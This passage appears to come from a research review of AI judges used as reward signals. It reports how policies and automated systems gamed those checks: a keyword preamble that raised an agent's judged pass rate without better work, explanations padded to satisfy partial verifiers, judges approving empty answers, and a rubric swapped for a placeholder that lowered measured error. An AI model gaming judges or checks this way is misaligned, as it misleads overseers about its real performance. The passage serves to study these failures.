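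Zhou tested a looser version on 120 programming problems, using best-of-16 selection instead of training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge chose one. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the pass rate of the chosen programs was 38 percentage points above their true success rate. The gap shrank to 23 points when the judge first sketched its own solution. A 14-billion-parameter judge that also sketched a solution did no better. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model as judge, sketching a solution widened the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong.

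Two correct programs can look different, so the judge could not check for a match, as it could with numbers. This may be why a large gap remained even with the better judges. Making the judge write a complete program instead of a sketch hardly changed the results.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether models that solve problems well also judge them well. Zhou's method depends on how well the judge solves the problems that the policy gets wrong, and these tend to become harder as the policy improves.

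Suppose a judge solves 93 of 100 problems and the policy solves 90. In the worst case, the policy also fails all seven problems the judge fails, and gives the same wrong answers. The judge would then accept seven of the policy's ten wrong answers, making the pass rate 97% instead of 90%. The judge would also reject correct answers to the problems it got wrong, so training would discourage the policy from solving them.

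### Essays and pictures

Essays have no single correct answer to match, but a judge can still write its own essay first. The prompt for the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, reprinted in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), similarly tells the judge to answer the user's request itself before comparing two assistants' answers with its own. However, deciding which essay is better remains a matter of judgement, and an essay's wording can influence that judgement.

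The keyword preamble in Wahi's system fooled a judge of this kind, which compared an AI agent's explanations with those written by human contract reviewers. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects. Human-written references did not prevent this, so a reference written by the judge itself is unlikely to do better.

Some parts of a picture have correct answers that a program can check, such as the number of giraffes or the spelling on a sign. But a generator trained only on such checks can lose image quality, as happened in the Flow-GRPO experiments. Zhou suggests that for open-ended work the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests before seeing the output, but has not tried this.

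### Judges that solve the problem and approve an empty answer

Zhao and colleagues seem to suggest, contrary to Zhou, that solving the problem makes a judge less reliable. They suspected that large judges accept empty openers because the judges compare the reference answer with their own solution and mostly ignore the policy's response.

Zhou's set-up, by contrast, has no reference answer and requires the policy's answer to match the judge's. An empty opener contains no answer to match, so it should fail, although Zhou did not test one. The findings do not conflict, because solving the problem first helps only if the verdict then depends on the policy's answer.

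The evidence for Zhao and colleagues' explanation is mixed. They occasionally saw Claude 4 Sonnet solve a problem itself and compare the reference answer with its own. Asking a 7-billion-parameter judge to reason step by step, and taking the majority of five verdicts, raised its acceptance of empty answers on school arithmetic from 13 to 88 per cent, which fits the explanation. But Claude 4 accepted only 12 per cent of empty answers overall, compared with 67 per cent for the largest Qwen judge. Removing the question also helped much less on open-domain questions than on arithmetic.

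*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) adds evidence that judges rely on their own knowledge even when told to use a reference. It replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, and the judges often failed to grade by the wrong references. The references in Zhao and colleagues' tests were correct, so the same habit could lead a judge to approve an empty response.

### When an exact check covers too little

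Zhou's method compares only final answers, so it can reward a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied checks that cover only part of what matters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action. Each case had features such as the user's role and the type of data, and a program could calculate which features had determined the decision. The true score rewarded an explanation for citing those features and no others.

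The researchers trained the policy for 150 steps with each of several rewards and used the exact program to track the true score, which started at 0.73. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

| What the reward checked | True score after training | Features cited, early to late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact true score | 0.84 and 0.91 | 5.3 to 3.9, and 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision | 0.67 and 0.64 | 6.0 to 7.5, and 5.1 to 8.6 |
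| Whether the explanation included the features that mattered | 0.69 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Whether the explanation stated the right decision | 0.71 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| The true score, with an AI model listing the cited features | 0.87 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

The second and third rewards had no penalty for irrelevant features, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one run with the second reward, the training reward reached 0.94 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.67. With the fourth reward, nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the outputs in a group received the same reward and the policy learned nothing. Zhou's method could have the same problem once a policy gets most final answers right.

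The AI model in the last row did no measurable harm, though this was a single run. It only listed the features an explanation cited, and a program calculated the score from that list. As in Zhou's method, the model did a limited task and an exact rule determined the reward.

After these runs, Arunkumar and colleagues tested the checkers directly on pairs of prepared explanations. The AI-based checker preferred the worse explanation 9 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the second reward and 45 per cent for the fourth. When they repeated the experiments with different software and models, the second reward again led to lower true scores than exact training in all ten runs. The gap was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with at least 0.20 in the original runs, and they could not explain why it was smaller.

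### Mechanical checks that overrule the judge

Wahi keeps an AI reviewer but lets mechanical checks overrule its approval. Over about 50 rounds of improving agents' prompts, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes. Some broke simple rules, for instance by adding too many examples or telling the agent to read files. Six passed both the mechanical checks and the AI reviewer but lowered the agent's pass rate when the system retested it, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

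Ordinary code can also reward the wrong thing. In an early version, the system replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, after which the scoring program could not read the judge's output and filled in a middling score of 3 each time. These 3s were closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the change until a person noticed.

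Retesting is also only as reliable as the method used to determine the pass rate. For free-form contract work, an AI judge determined it, so a change like the keyword preamble could pass the retest without improving the work.
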